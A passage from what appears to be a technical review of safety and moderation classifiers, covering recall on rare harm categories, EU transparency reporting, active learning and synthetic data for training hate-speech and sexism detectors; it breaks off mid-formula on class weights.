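A filter's recall for a broad category can hide poor recall for a rare type of content within it. Suppose a test has 1,000 texts under "unethical acts", of which 50 are sexual harassment. A filter that finds 96 percent of the other texts but only 40 percent of the harassment has a recall of 93 percent for the whole category.

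Llama Guard lists harassment among sex-related crimes, next to trafficking and assault, so a crude but legal remark to a colleague may not clearly belong there. The remark may not fit "hate" or "sexual content" either, since the latter covers erotica.

Filters are also hard to compare because they use different categories. *LionGuard 2* maps each filter's categories to a common set. It counts OpenAI's "harassment" as insults and "harassment/threatening" as violence, so a threat against a woman may be counted as neither insults nor hate. Microsoft's Azure filter has a single "hate" category, which *LionGuard 2* matches to either insults or hate. A score for insults therefore reflects a dedicated category in OpenAI's filter but only part of a broader one in Microsoft's.

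### Detection rates in independent tests

The Qwen Team reports Qwen3Guard's F1 scores for whole benchmarks. The largest generative model scores 99.5 out of 100 on SimpleSafetyTests and 100 on HarmBench in strict mode, which counts "controversial" verdicts as unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard 4 scores 98 and 97 in the same comparison. Judging by these scores, both filters seem to catch nearly everything.

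*BELLS-O* (2026), an independent evaluation, found larger gaps. It tested filters on 100 harmful texts in each of eleven categories and measured each filter's recall, the share of those texts it detected. The table gives recall in percent for five of the categories. OpenAI developed gpt-oss-safeguard from gpt-oss-120b, a general-purpose model.

| Filter | Hate speech | Self-harm | Privacy | Sexual content | Weapons of mass destruction |
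|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 85 | 91 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75 | 93 | 98 | 92 | 99 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 | 83 | 89 | 92 | 99 | 98 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 42 | 64 | 69 | 80 | 77 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 3 | 36 | 0 | 4 | 58 |

Qwen3Guard, gpt-oss-120b and Llama Guard 4 each detected hate speech least often of the eleven categories. Each category had 100 texts, so small differences may be due to chance. Qwen3Guard's 95 percent intervals for hate speech (77 to 91 percent) and self-harm (84 to 95 percent) overlap. But Llama Guard 4's interval for hate speech (33 to 52 percent) is far below its interval for sexual content (71 to 87 percent).

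ShieldGemma's results may partly reflect how the testers prompted it. The filter checks a text against the policy in its prompt. It detected some texts about weapons and self-harm but almost none about hate or sex, as one would expect if the prompt had contained only ShieldGemma's policy on dangerous content. In the Qwen Team's comparison, a larger ShieldGemma model had an F1 of 82 on OpenAI's moderation benchmark.

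A shortage of training data probably doesn't explain the low rates on hate speech. Markov and colleagues had trouble finding public datasets on self-harm, while researchers have published many on hate speech. If scarcity were the main cause, the filters should detect self-harm less often than hate speech, but all five rows show the opposite. This comparison is indirect because it doesn't use the number of training examples each developer had for each category. Requests for help with a chemical weapon may be easier to recognise than hate speech because they often contain technical terms, whereas hate can be implicit. The hate speech texts in *BELLS-O* may also have been harder to classify than the others.

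A detection rate also leaves out false alarms. In strict mode, Qwen3Guard catches more harmful texts but flags more harmless ones too. And a single rate for hate speech doesn't show whether a filter misses hatred of women more often than hatred of other groups, as Hy4 did in Wang and Song's tests.

Filters show similar gaps on other kinds of harm. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested filters against companies' workplace policies. The benchmark divides one company's policy into thirteen risk categories. On that policy, a filter called LLM Guard averaged 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its category scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.90.

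### How the mix of training texts changed Qwen3Guard

The Qwen Team's own experiments show that the mix of training examples affects a modern safety filter. Doubling the ratio of safe to unsafe training texts from 1:1 to 2:1 made the filter more permissive, so it labelled some borderline texts safe that it had previously labelled unsafe.

Bayes' rule predicts this change, because training on two safe texts for every unsafe one, instead of equal numbers, halves the odds that a text is unsafe.

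The team used this effect to create the "controversial" label. It split the training data in half and trained two models on each half, one with extra safe texts and one with extra unsafe texts. Each pair then labelled the other half of the data, and texts on which the models disagreed became "controversial". The label therefore marks texts whose verdict depends on the training mix. (The report contradicts itself about which mix made a model stricter, but the method works either way.)

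The harm categories in Qwen3Guard's training data came from a vote among several Qwen models. A similar vote on whether texts were safe had an F1 above 0.9 against human labels, but that figure doesn't measure how accurately the models chose categories. If the models tended to confuse harassment with sexual content, Qwen3Guard probably learned the same confusion.

### What "accuracy" means in EU law

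Social media platforms have legal reporting duties that most filter developers don't. Article 15(1)(e) of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Article 42 requires very large platforms (more than 45 million monthly users in the EU) to also break these figures down by official EU language. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) describes the EU's transparency regime as the most developed and predicts that other jurisdictions will copy its structure.

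Wei and colleagues base their case for precision and recall partly on the EU's AI Act, which requires "accuracy" from high-risk systems. The Act grew out of guidelines by an EU expert group, which warned in a footnote that accuracy may not be the best measure for every application and mentioned F1, false positives and false negatives as alternatives. Wei and colleagues conclude that "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act can also mean whichever measure suits the task.

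They then connect the two kinds of error to rights in the EU Charter. Precision reflects freedom of expression, because a false positive removes lawful speech. Recall reflects the right to non-discrimination, because a false negative leaves discriminatory content online. A platform trades precision against recall when it sets its threshold, and publishing both figures would reveal that choice. The link between recall and non-discrimination is convincing for hate speech and sexual harassment, but weaker for scams or copyright violations.

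Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a filter. Wei and colleagues tested a crude filter of ten keywords on 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 100,000 of which were toxic. The filter was nearly 95 percent accurate, but it found only a third of the toxic comments, and only 58 percent of the 57,000 comments it removed were toxic.

### Estimating recall from a sample

Precision is fairly cheap to estimate, because people only have to check a random sample of what the system removed. Recall also requires an estimate of what it missed. If a system removed $R$ items with precision $P$, and a share $p$ of the $V$ items still visible break the rules, then

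$$\text{recall} = \frac{RP}{RP + Vp}$$

The difficulty is that $p$ is usually small. To estimate it to within 20 percent of its value with 95 percent confidence, a simple random sample needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,(1-p)}{0.2^2\,p}$$

items. That is about 9,500 items if 1 percent of visible content breaks the rules, and 96,000 if 0.1 percent does. For a share of 0.025 percent, the rate of violent hate in the Twitter study, it would be about 384,000.

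Wei and colleagues reduce this work with stratified sampling:

1. Train a classifier to score the visible items by how likely they are to break the rules.
2. Sort the items by score and divide them into bins of equal size.
3. Have people label a small pilot sample from each bin.
4. Take most of the remaining labels from bins where the pilot found a mixture of harmful and harmless items. The ideal number for bin $h$ is $n_h = n\,N_h\sigma_h / \sum_k N_k\sigma_k$, where $n$ is the total number of labels, $N_h$ the number of items in the bin and $\sigma_h$ the standard deviation of their labels.
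5. Combine the results in proportion to the size of the bins, so that $\hat{p} = \sum_h (N_h/N)\,\hat{p}_h$, where $\hat{p}_h$ is the harmful share found in bin $h$ and $N$ is the total number of items.

As a simplified example, suppose that a classifier puts 10 percent of comments in a risky bin, where 20 percent are personal attacks, and the rest in a safer bin, where 2 percent are. Overall, 3.8 percent of comments are attacks. Assigning 24 percent of the labels to the risky bin, according to the formula in step 4, makes the estimate as precise as one from a random sample with a third more labels.

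A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the result, because people supply the labels and step 5 corrects for the uneven sampling. On the news comments, the best version needed up to half as many labels as random sampling, while the worst didn't reduce the number needed. For rare violations, larger pilot samples helped but more bins didn't, because each bin then had too few labels to estimate how mixed it was.

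### Personal attacks on Reddit

Wei and colleagues then applied the method to comments from six Reddit communities in December 2022. They estimated how many of the personal attacks in each community had been taken down by moderators or software. For each community, they labelled 400 visible comments, 50 from each of eight bins.

| Community | Visible comments that are attacks | Comments removed | Estimated recall | Labels saved by stratifying |
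|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 7.0% | 0.8% | 10% | 26% |
| r/AskReddit | 4.8% | 0.7% | 13% | 33% |
| r/wow | 4.3% | 0.8% | 15% | 15% |
| r/pcmasterrace | 4.0% | 0.9% | 18% | 42% |
| r/sex | 3.0% | 2.1% | 41% | 30% |
| r/legaladvice | 1.5% | 7.7% | 84% | 33% |

These recall figures are upper limits because the researchers couldn't read the removed comments and assumed that every one was a personal attack. This is especially doubtful for r/legaladvice, where moderators also remove many comments for being off topic. If only a tenth of its removed comments were attacks, recall would be about 34 percent instead of 84.

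The published confidence intervals also seem too narrow. For r/politics, the interval for the share of attacks is 6.4 to 7.6 percent. But by the study's own calculation, an estimate within 20 percent of the true value would take about 1,000 labels, and the researchers had 400. An interval of roughly 5 to 9 percent would be more consistent with 400 labels, and would put recall between about 8 and 14 percent. The finding that r/politics removed few of its attacks is still sound, but the finding that it had a larger share of attacks than r/AskReddit is less certain than the study suggests.

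The case study also shows that the law does not fully specify how to measure recall. A platform could measure it against national law or its own rules, and over all visible content or only the posts that users have reported. The Reddit figures combine human and automated removals, whereas the Act requires figures only for automated ones. Two platforms' recall figures could therefore measure very different things.

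### The first reports under the common template

An early draft of the Commission's template would have required only an "accuracy rate" and an "error rate". The final version requires accuracy, precision and recall, with separate rows for each classifier and, for the largest platforms, each language. It applies to data collected from July 2025, and the first reports were due at the end of February 2026.

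The template requires platforms to break down some figures by detailed category of harm, such as the number of posts that users report as illegal and the number of removals, but it doesn't require error rates for each category. The subcategories of "Cyber violence against women" include harassment, stalking, incitement to hatred, intimate images shared without consent and deepfakes. A platform must count a post that incites violence against women under this category instead of general hate speech. But it doesn't have to report how many posts it missed, so readers can't tell whether 10,000 removals for harassing women covered nearly all the harassment on the platform or a tenth of it.

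The European Commission encourages platforms to break the data down further and, "where possible", to describe how errors vary between demographic groups. It also requires a measure of how much harmful content users see, such as its share of all views. If a platform estimated the share of visible posts that break each rule, it could combine those estimates with its removal figures to estimate recall for each category.

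The template's wording on recall is confusing because platforms are asked to report "accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content", but recall also depends on the harmful content a system did not remove. A platform that checked only removed posts would find no misses and calculate a recall of 100 percent. To get a useful figure, it also has to sample visible posts, and it can choose how to do so under the template.

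According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, TikTok reported removing about 112 million items in the second half of 2025, including comments for the first time. Automated systems acted on 93.8 percent of the violating content without prior human review, and TikTok later confirmed 97.6 percent of those decisions as accurate. The remaining 2.4 percent would amount to about 2.5 million mistaken removals. The 97.6 percent figure measures precision, so it doesn't show how much harassment or hate the systems missed. It also covers every kind of violation, and regulated goods were among the largest categories, so precision for sexism could be much lower without noticeably changing the overall figure.

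The common format makes it easier to compare the number of removals, and the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) gives cyber violence as an example. The categories also match those in the Commission's Transparency Database, to which platforms submit a statement of reasons for each moderation decision, so researchers can check one source against the other. Such checks are needed because an earlier audit of the database, described in *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), found that social media platforms formally complied with the rules but left out many optional details and submitted entries that conflicted with their own transparency reports.

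### The Oversight Board on LLM moderation

Platforms are replacing older classifiers with LLMs. In March 2026, Meta announced plans to use more advanced AI models for moderation on its platforms, including Facebook and Instagram. It said the models would find more violations and work in 98 percent of the languages used online. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, responded within days.

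In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's four co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the prospect that LLMs might wrongly remove fewer posts, explain decisions better and spare human reviewers from seeing the worst material. But they warned that AI systems still handle sarcasm, humour and coded language poorly, and may be biased. They called for independent oversight and regular audits based on actual performance, and urged Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

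In October, the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced a study that will produce industry-wide guidance. The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system. It asked the public how LLMs compare with existing classifiers and human reviewers, when a system should pass cases to people, and how to prevent bias and invented output. It also asked about images and video, languages with little data, appeals, and ways to test and audit the systems. None of the questions is specifically about error rates for each category of harm, but the one about audits could cover them.

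In its reply to the Board, CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, described an Instagram video that celebrated the Holocaust and used a juice box emoji to refer to Jews, because "juice" sounds like "Jews". It also asked the Board to consider whether LLMs enforce the rules consistently in comments, usernames and audio, and against accounts with many followers. A high overall detection rate for hate speech could hide failures in any of these areas.

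Meta's change could also make the EU reports less informative. A platform with separate classifiers for bullying, hate and nudity has to report precision and recall for each one, which gives readers a rough idea of its performance in each category. If a single LLM replaced all three, the template would require only one set of figures. The Commission could prevent this by requiring precision and recall for each category that platforms already use to report their removals.

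## Adding examples of rare categories

If a classifier misses a rare category because it was trained on few examples of it, the obvious remedy is to add more. The easiest way is to copy the examples already in the dataset. Developers can also search for more real ones, use the classifier to select texts for people to label, or generate new examples with a language model.

### Copying and editing examples

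Oversampling repeats the training examples of a rare category. If each example of category $k$ appears $m_k$ times, the cross-entropy loss becomes

$$L = \sum_k \frac{m_k n_k}{\sum_j m_j n_j}\,L_k$$

where $n_k$ is the original number of examples and $L_k$ their average loss. Fifteen copies of each of the 47 condescending explanations in EDOS make 705, nearly as many as the 717 descriptive attacks. The larger number of descriptive attacks then no longer pulls ambiguous posts towards that label.

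Copies contain no new wording, so a phrase that was missing from the 47 posts is still missing. Copying also strengthens accidental patterns. A neutral word that appears by chance in two of the 47 posts appears in 30 of the 705, which makes it look like a reliable sign of the category. Developers also have to set the test posts aside before copying, or the classifier will be tested on posts it was trained on.

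Simple editing methods vary the copies by swapping, inserting or deleting words at random. These methods work better for open insults than for implicit sexism. For example, deleting "for a woman" from "She drives well for a woman" leaves an ordinary compliment that is still labelled "backhanded compliment".

*A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (Casula and Tonelli, 2024) compared such methods with text generated by four small language models. Casula and Tonelli started with 1,000 social media posts and added about 30,000 artificial ones. The older methods often did better than the language models, and combining the two tended to work best. For hate based on origin, religion or disability, the best set-ups improved F1 by more than 10 percent. They also cite their earlier study, in which plain oversampling sometimes did about as well as generated text. The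 largest model in the 2024 study had 1.3 billion parameters, so current models might do better.

Their method for removing mislabelled texts may also have limited how much the language models helped. The researchers kept a generated text only if a classifier trained on the same 1,000 posts gave it the intended label. This removes errors, but probably also removes unfamiliar kinds of hate, which the classifier most needed to learn.

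### Searching for more real examples

New real examples can supply the missing wording. The GitHub study *Beyond Binary Moderation* used keyword searches to find 146 comments for six categories that had fewer than 40 examples each. One researcher shortlisted comments, a second checked them, and they dropped any they disagreed on. This made the labels more reliable but left out ambiguous comments, so the new examples may be easier to classify than those in actual use.

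A keyword can also favour one part of a category in ways that are hard to foresee. In news coverage of contraception, for example, articles that use the seemingly precise search term "birth control" lean heavily towards Catholic views on the subject (Silcock and Löwe, 2026, *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*). Using real posts from another dataset can also fail, as it did when Rydelek and colleagues added EXIST posts to EDOS.

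### OpenAI's active-learning pipeline

In active learning, people label the texts that the current classifier selects, the developer retrains the classifier on the larger dataset, and the cycle repeats. Markov and colleagues built OpenAI's moderation classifier this way. Each round had five steps:

1. Draw a large random sample of production traffic and mask any personal information.
2. Score every text with the latest classifier, once for each of eight categories of harm.
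3. Select texts in three ways: some at random from the whole sample, some at random from those that score above a threshold in a category, and some whose score is closest to 0.5.
4. Pool the selected texts and reweight them by their metadata, giving each group of texts a weight proportional to the square root of its size. A group of 10,000 texts then counts ten times as much as a group of 100, instead of a hundred times as much.
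5. Have people label the result, add it to the training data, train a new classifier and return to step 1.

The random texts keep part of the dataset representative, and they can include harm that the classifier misses. The high-scoring texts supply many real violations, along with false alarms that training needs to correct. The classifier's predictions are least certain for texts that score near 0.5. The team changed the mixture over time, depending on which categories most needed improvement.

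To test the pipeline, Markov and colleagues trained a classifier on 6,000 labelled public texts. In each of three rounds, the classifier scored 500,000 production samples, and the team labelled about 2,000 of them before retraining it. They ran the procedure twice, selecting the samples to label once with active learning and once at random. About 40 percent of the texts that active learning selected were harmful, compared with 3.4 percent of the random ones.

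| Category | Share of random selection | Share of active selection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |

The ratio of 22 for hateful threats is the highest of the eight but also the least certain. If the shares cover all three rounds, active learning found about 40 hateful threats and random selection found about two. With one more threat in the random selection, the ratio would have been about 15.

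Markov and colleagues also report that active learning improved the classifier's area under the precision-recall curve on rare categories by up to ten times, measured on about 5,500 production samples. The paper's curves rise faster with active learning than with random selection in every category. A tenfold gain is easier from a very low start. In another of the paper's experiments, a classifier trained only on public data had an area of 0.063 for self-harm, and ten times that would still be only 0.63. Unless the team enriched the test set, it also had few examples of the rarest harms, because 5,500 random samples would contain one or two hateful threats.

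### Where active learning helps and where it fails

*TAR on Social Media* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) had already compared OpenAI's two main ways of selecting texts, which are picking the highest-scoring ones and picking the uncertain ones. It adapted a method that lawyers use to find relevant documents in large archives, and measured how many posts people would have to review to find 80 percent of those in a category. Active learning reduced this number by 20 to 55 percent. For personal attacks on Wikipedia, which made up 13 percent of comments, picking the highest-scoring texts worked worse because they were too alike to improve the classifier much. For categories below 2 percent, the two methods performed similarly, since even the highest-scoring texts had uncertain classifications. For one of these categories, sexism, which made up 0.3 percent of posts on the site ASKfm, extra random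 examples stopped helping after the first round, while both active methods kept reducing the number of posts to review.

*Hope vs. Hate* (2025), a study of comments on LGBTQ+ news, selected high-scoring comments to add examples to two weak categories. For each news channel, a fine-tuned Llama model classified 50,000 comments, and annotators labelled the 150 it most confidently called negative and the 150 it most confidently called neutral. The 900 new labels improved the model, especially on neutral comments, although these remained the smallest category.

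Active learning can also repeat the bias of its first examples. Silcock and Löwe tested this on 39,565 social media comments, of which about 1.3 percent were hate speech against a religious group. Their classifier began with 100 labelled comments, including 50 hateful ones that all targeted Muslims, as might happen after a keyword search. It then selected 100 comments in each of ten rounds. The table gives averages over 25 runs.

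| How the classifier chose comments | Recall, hate against Muslims | Recall, hate against other religions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 49% | 17% | 0.13 |
| Closest to 0.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.06 |
| Least like the labelled comments | 53% | 55% | 0.16 |

Choosing uncertain comments worked worst because the classifier was confidently wrong about hate against Jews or Christians. It gave those comments low scores, never near 0.5, so people rarely saw them. The method in the last row, discriminative active learning, does not rely on that score. It trains a second model to tell labelled comments from unlabelled ones, then selects the comments to which this model gives the highest probability of being unlabelled. Of the 101 hateful comments this method found, 94 targeted religions other than Islam.

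Uncertainty sampling found 69 hateful comments, while random selection would find around ten, yet the classifier trained on the random selection was better. So more examples of a rare category don't guarantee a better classifier. Uncertainty sampling also did worst when the first 50 hateful comments covered all the religions, so the biased start wasn't the only cause of its poor result.

The same method worked well on news articles. Starting with only world news, it learned to find 90 percent of the sports articles in the same target category. Topics are easier to tell apart than hate and harmless comments, so the classifier's scores were more useful. OpenAI's classifier also had better scores, since it started from 6,000 labelled texts instead of 100, and its pipeline didn't depend on uncertainty alone. Even the best method in the hate speech test had a precision below 0.2, so more than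 four out of five of its flags were wrong.

Active learning adds little if the category is already common in the collection. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) tested active learning on German TikTok comments about politics. A language model first reduced 277,902 comments to 25,974 about immigration, about 22 percent of which were hostile to immigrants. None of the four active-learning methods tested reliably beat random selection from this smaller collection.

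Hakimi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label their whole collection for $28, while 3,800 human labels cost $316. When tested against human judgements, classifiers trained on the GPT labels had a higher macro-F1 than those trained on human labels in three of four cases, for example 0.77 against 0.73. They were also more confident in their errors, 11 to 30 percent of which had a confidence above 0.9, compared with 2 to 14 percent for classifiers trained on human labels. A platform that sends only uncertain cases to moderators would therefore catch fewer of these errors.

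This approach is harder to use for a rare category because most of the texts the labelling model assigns to it may be false alarms. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) had several models label web text for hate and found that severe skew remained a major problem. The extra labels raised F1 by 10.6 percent for a one-billion-parameter model but by only 0.6 percent for a 14-billion-parameter model.

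### Synthetic posts for five subcategories of EDOS

Synthetic examples are training texts that a language model writes to supplement scarce real ones. Khan and colleagues used GPT-4o to write them for five subcategories of EDOS: threats of harm, dehumanising attacks, backhanded compliments, condescending explanations, and support for the mistreatment of individual women. Each prompt contained a real post, the definition of its subcategory, and instructions to keep the sexist intent and imitate the informal style of Reddit or Gab. GPT-4o wrote three variants of each of the 442 real posts, 1,326 in total, and each variant kept the label of its original.

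The researchers then fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, Mistral-7B and DTFN, which combines DeBERTa with RoBERTa. For the final result, they labelled each post by a vote among several versions of these models, using Mistral-7B's answer to break ties. The table gives macro-F1 on the eleven subcategories, with the best checkpoint shown where the study reports several for a model.

| Model | No synthetic posts | Five subcategories, plain prompt | Five subcategories, with definitions | All eleven, with definitions |
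|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.509 | 0.547 | 0.557 | 0.543 |
| DTFN | 0.525 | 0.547 | 0.539 | 0.538 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.483 | 0.491 | 0.512 | 0.485 |
| Ensemble | 0.521 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.561 |

Synthetic posts written with definitions improved the ensemble by 0.081, but the single models by only 0.014 to 0.048. Compared with the plain prompt, definitions helped Mistral-7B by 0.021 and DeBERTa by 0.010, while DTFN did slightly worse with them. Most of the advantage of definitions therefore appears only after the models vote. Without synthetic posts, the ensemble was no better than DTFN alone. It beat the best single model by 0.045 with definitions for five subcategories, but by less than 0.02 with the plain prompt or with all eleven subcategories. The definitions may have made the models' errors more varied, so that the errors cancelled out more often, but chance could also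 have produced one unusually good ensemble.

The way Khan and colleagues selected their models makes chance a more likely explanation for their results. In their tables, they compare checkpoints, numbers of augmented subcategories and tie-breakers by test-set score. With DTFN as the tie-breaker, for instance, the ensemble scored 0.590 instead of 0.602, a difference that a single post in a rare subcategory can make. If a team tries many combinations and reports the best test score, part of that score is luck. It would be fairer to make every choice on the development set and use the test set once.

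The five subcategories contain 126 of the 970 sexist test posts but have 45 percent of the weight in macro-F1. Using definitions instead of the plain prompt raises the ensemble's macro-F1 by 0.042. If that gain came evenly from the five subcategories, and each new correct answer replaced a wrong one, it would take about 12 more correctly classified posts. The paper's error analysis reports 42 more correct answers among the 57 dehumanising attacks with synthetic posts than without them, and 8 more among the 14 condescending explanations. Gains of that size in these two subcategories could account for the whole rise from 0.521 to 0.602.

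Augmenting all eleven subcategories helped less than augmenting only the five sparse ones, as Bayes' rule would predict. Adding three variants of every post leaves each subcategory's share unchanged, so there are still 15 descriptive attacks for each condescending explanation. Adding variants for only the five sparse subcategories lowers that ratio to about four to one. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the new balance, which copying the posts would also have produced. The study doesn't report a test with copied posts, so it can't show how much the new wording contributed. But augmenting all eleven raised the ensemble's score from 0.521 to 0.561 without changing the balance, which suggests that the new wording helped too.

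The gains were smaller on the simpler EDOS tasks. Synthetic posts generated from a prompt with definitions raised the ensemble's score from 0.703 to 0.728 on four categories and from 0.860 to 0.877 on the binary task, where the plain prompt did equally well. A second method, contextual semantic expansion, adds an explanation of tone, stereotypes and intent to existing training posts that a classifier got wrong. It scored slightly higher on the binary task, at 0.882, but only 0.564 on the eleven subcategories.

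### How many real examples synthetic text needs

Timoneda (2025), in *The Synthetic Imputation Approach*, measured how many real examples this kind of method needs. For each new text, GPT-4o received five real examples drawn at random and wrote a text with the same idea but a different structure. The two categories were speeches that leaders gave abroad and nostalgic sentences in party manifestos. With 75 real examples, adding synthetic ones worked as well as using the full set of 218 speeches or 151 sentences. With 50, the synthetic texts were too alike, and the measured scores were 2 to 4 percent too high. Timoneda advises against using the method with fewer than 50 real examples.

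If the same limits held for sexism, the 47 original examples of condescending explanations would be too few, while the 56 threats of harm and 64 backhanded compliments would be borderline. However, political speeches may be an easier case than sexism. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Cross-domain Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2025) cites studies in which synthetic text clearly helped classify film reviews and question types but often made irony detection worse. Backhanded compliments resemble irony in that their literal meaning differs from what the writer intends.

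### Why OpenAI's synthetic data both helped and hurt

OpenAI used GPT-3 to generate the first training examples for self-harm and graphic violence from templates with randomly chosen details, such as the narrator's age and the type of text. For subcategories that stayed rare after several rounds of active learning, OpenAI used GPT-3 to generate new texts from a few real ones, and people labelled the results. Markov and colleagues report a clear improvement from these texts but give no figure.

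An early classifier labelled the phrase "black women." as hateful, so the team built a third set from sentence templates that tended to cause such errors, filling them with either a group of people or an object. An insulting generalisation about a group counted as hateful, but the same sentence about a black blanket counted as safe, so the classifier could no longer rely on the insult or the group's name alone. With 69,000 curated synthetic examples, the area under the precision-recall curve for hate rose from 0.417 to 0.551.

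The table shows this area for classifiers trained on 90,000 public texts, on those texts plus the synthetic examples, and on all of these plus 60,000 labelled production texts.

| Category | Public texts | With synthetic examples | With production texts as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Hateful threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
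| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

Adding synthetic examples barely improved the score for self-harm, and the score for graphic violence fell. This is unsurprising if most of the synthetic examples dealt with hate. Adding real production texts improved the scores for every category far more, partly because the test texts came from the same traffic.

The team also tried adding synthetic text in bulk, generating twice as many texts as their labelled dataset contained. They took each label from the prompt, so a text counted as harmful if they had prompted for harmful content. Adding these texts made the classifier worse. Markov and colleagues suspect that wrong labels harmed the performance of a model that already had plenty of good data, whereas most studies that report benefits started with only a handful of labels.

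This also helps to explain why Khan and colleagues got a better result, although nobody seems to have checked the labels of their variants either. Each variant stayed close to a real post with a known label, and the definition specified what GPT-4o should preserve. They added only 1,326 posts. The subcategories had just 47 to 200 real posts each, so there was much more to gain from adding examples. Their test posts also came from the same sources as the real posts they varied, while OpenAI needed a classifier for prompts that looked quite different from its public data.

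### Repetition and refusals

Language models can write unlimited amounts of abuse, but it tends to be repetitive. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, had models rewrite neutral sentences as toxic ones and used the pairs to train a system that makes toxic text polite. The models used between 293 and 367 different insults, compared with 390 in similar sentences written by people. They also relied heavily on a few words. One swear word appeared more than 15,000 times in text from Qwen3-32B, while the most common one in the human data appeared about 6,000 times.

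Systems trained on the synthetic sentences always did worse than the one trained on human data, with combined scores for politeness, meaning and fluency between 0.43 and 0.46, compared with 0.48. When the models generated the sentences from negative film reviews instead, the scores fell to between 0.32 and 0.36, although some of those sets had nearly as many different insults as the human one. The models often distorted the meaning of the reviews, so narrow vocabulary wasn't the only problem. The systems were also trained to rewrite text, and a classifier might suffer less from repeated swear words. Repetition could matter more for implicit abuse if stock phrases reveal the category, as they may have in GPT-4.1's Bengali comments about men.

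Refusals affect which models write the data. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to write short statements about 34 groups in the voice of varied personas, half of them positive and half negative. Claude 3 Haiku complied with 12 percent of the requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash with 20 percent, GPT-4o-mini with about 70 percent and Llama-3.1-8B with 99 percent. The commercial models' statements were also milder. Six automated judges labelled about 4 percent of them hateful, compared with 15 to 19 percent for the open models. As a result, five small open models wrote about 95 percent of the hateful texts. All eight models are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

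The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) also warns that synthetic abuse reflects the safety limits and biases of the model that generated it, including a tendency to avoid some categories of harm. The most severe categories, which are often rare, are likely to be affected most. This doesn't seem to have prevented Khan and colleagues from generating threats, since their counts show three variants for every post, including the threats.

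Personas made the texts more varied. The average distance between GPT-4o-mini's texts, on a scale where 0 means the same content, was 0.42 without personas and 0.58 with them. Using several models also helped. At 10,000 training texts, classifiers trained on the output of eight models had an average F1 about 4 points higher than those trained on the output of one. (The exact scores differ between the paper's text and tables, but using more models gave better results in both.) There is less direct evidence on whether synthetic abuse is also more stereotyped than real abuse. Human raters called only 3 percent of the persona descriptions stereotypical, but that rating doesn't cover the hateful texts.

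### Results on text from other sources

Zhang and colleagues selected 67,452 of these texts, half of them hateful, and tested classifiers on four datasets from other sources. One of the four, HateBenchSet, is also machine-written. DeBERTa-v3, trained only on the synthetic texts, had an F1 of 89 on HateBenchSet and between 71 and 79 on the three datasets of human posts. An average over all four therefore overstates how useful synthetic training is for human posts.

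The difference is clearer for classifiers already trained on human data. The table shows the change in F1, in points, after further training on the synthetic texts. The last column averages the three human-written datasets.

| Classifier | Change on machine-written texts | Average change on human-written texts |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify-BERT | +11.4 | +2.0 |
| Detoxify-RoBERTa | +9.0 | +0.7 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | +8.4 | 0.0 |
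| Cardiff-RoBERTa | +4.4 | −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +7.5 | +7.7 |

The first four models had been trained on human-written or human-labelled hate speech, and they improved mainly on machine-written text. Cardiff-RoBERTa lost 6 points on a dataset of tweets. Llama-3.1-8B had previously only been prompted, and it improved about equally on both kinds of text. This fits Markov and colleagues' explanation of their own results, since synthetic text helped most where the classifier started with no labelled data.

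A small set of synthetic examples can also help a classifier handle new topics. Zhang and colleagues generated 540 texts on recent targets of hate, such as older people and those who wore masks during the pandemic. Training on these texts raised Llama-3.1-8B's F1 from 61 to 77 on a benchmark of such topics.

When a classifier handles a group badly, adding examples about that group alone may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on roughly 2,000 synthetic texts about one group at a time. Its F1 rose from 23 to 55 on texts about women, but only from 39 to 41 on texts about men. Training on all 34 groups raised these scores to 80 and 85. The full set was about 34 times as large, so the improvement may come as much from the amount of text as from its breadth. This test also used only the machine-written benchmark.

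## Changing the training loss, the decision rule and the vote

A developer who can't get more examples can change how a classifier learns from the existing ones, or how it turns its scores into labels. Like copying posts, these methods add no new wording to the training data. Most of them help the classifier find more posts in a rare category but also increase false positives.

### Class weights

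Class weights multiply the loss on each training text by a number that is higher for rarer categories. The usual choice is the inverse-frequency weight

$$w_k = \frac{N}{K\,n_k}$$

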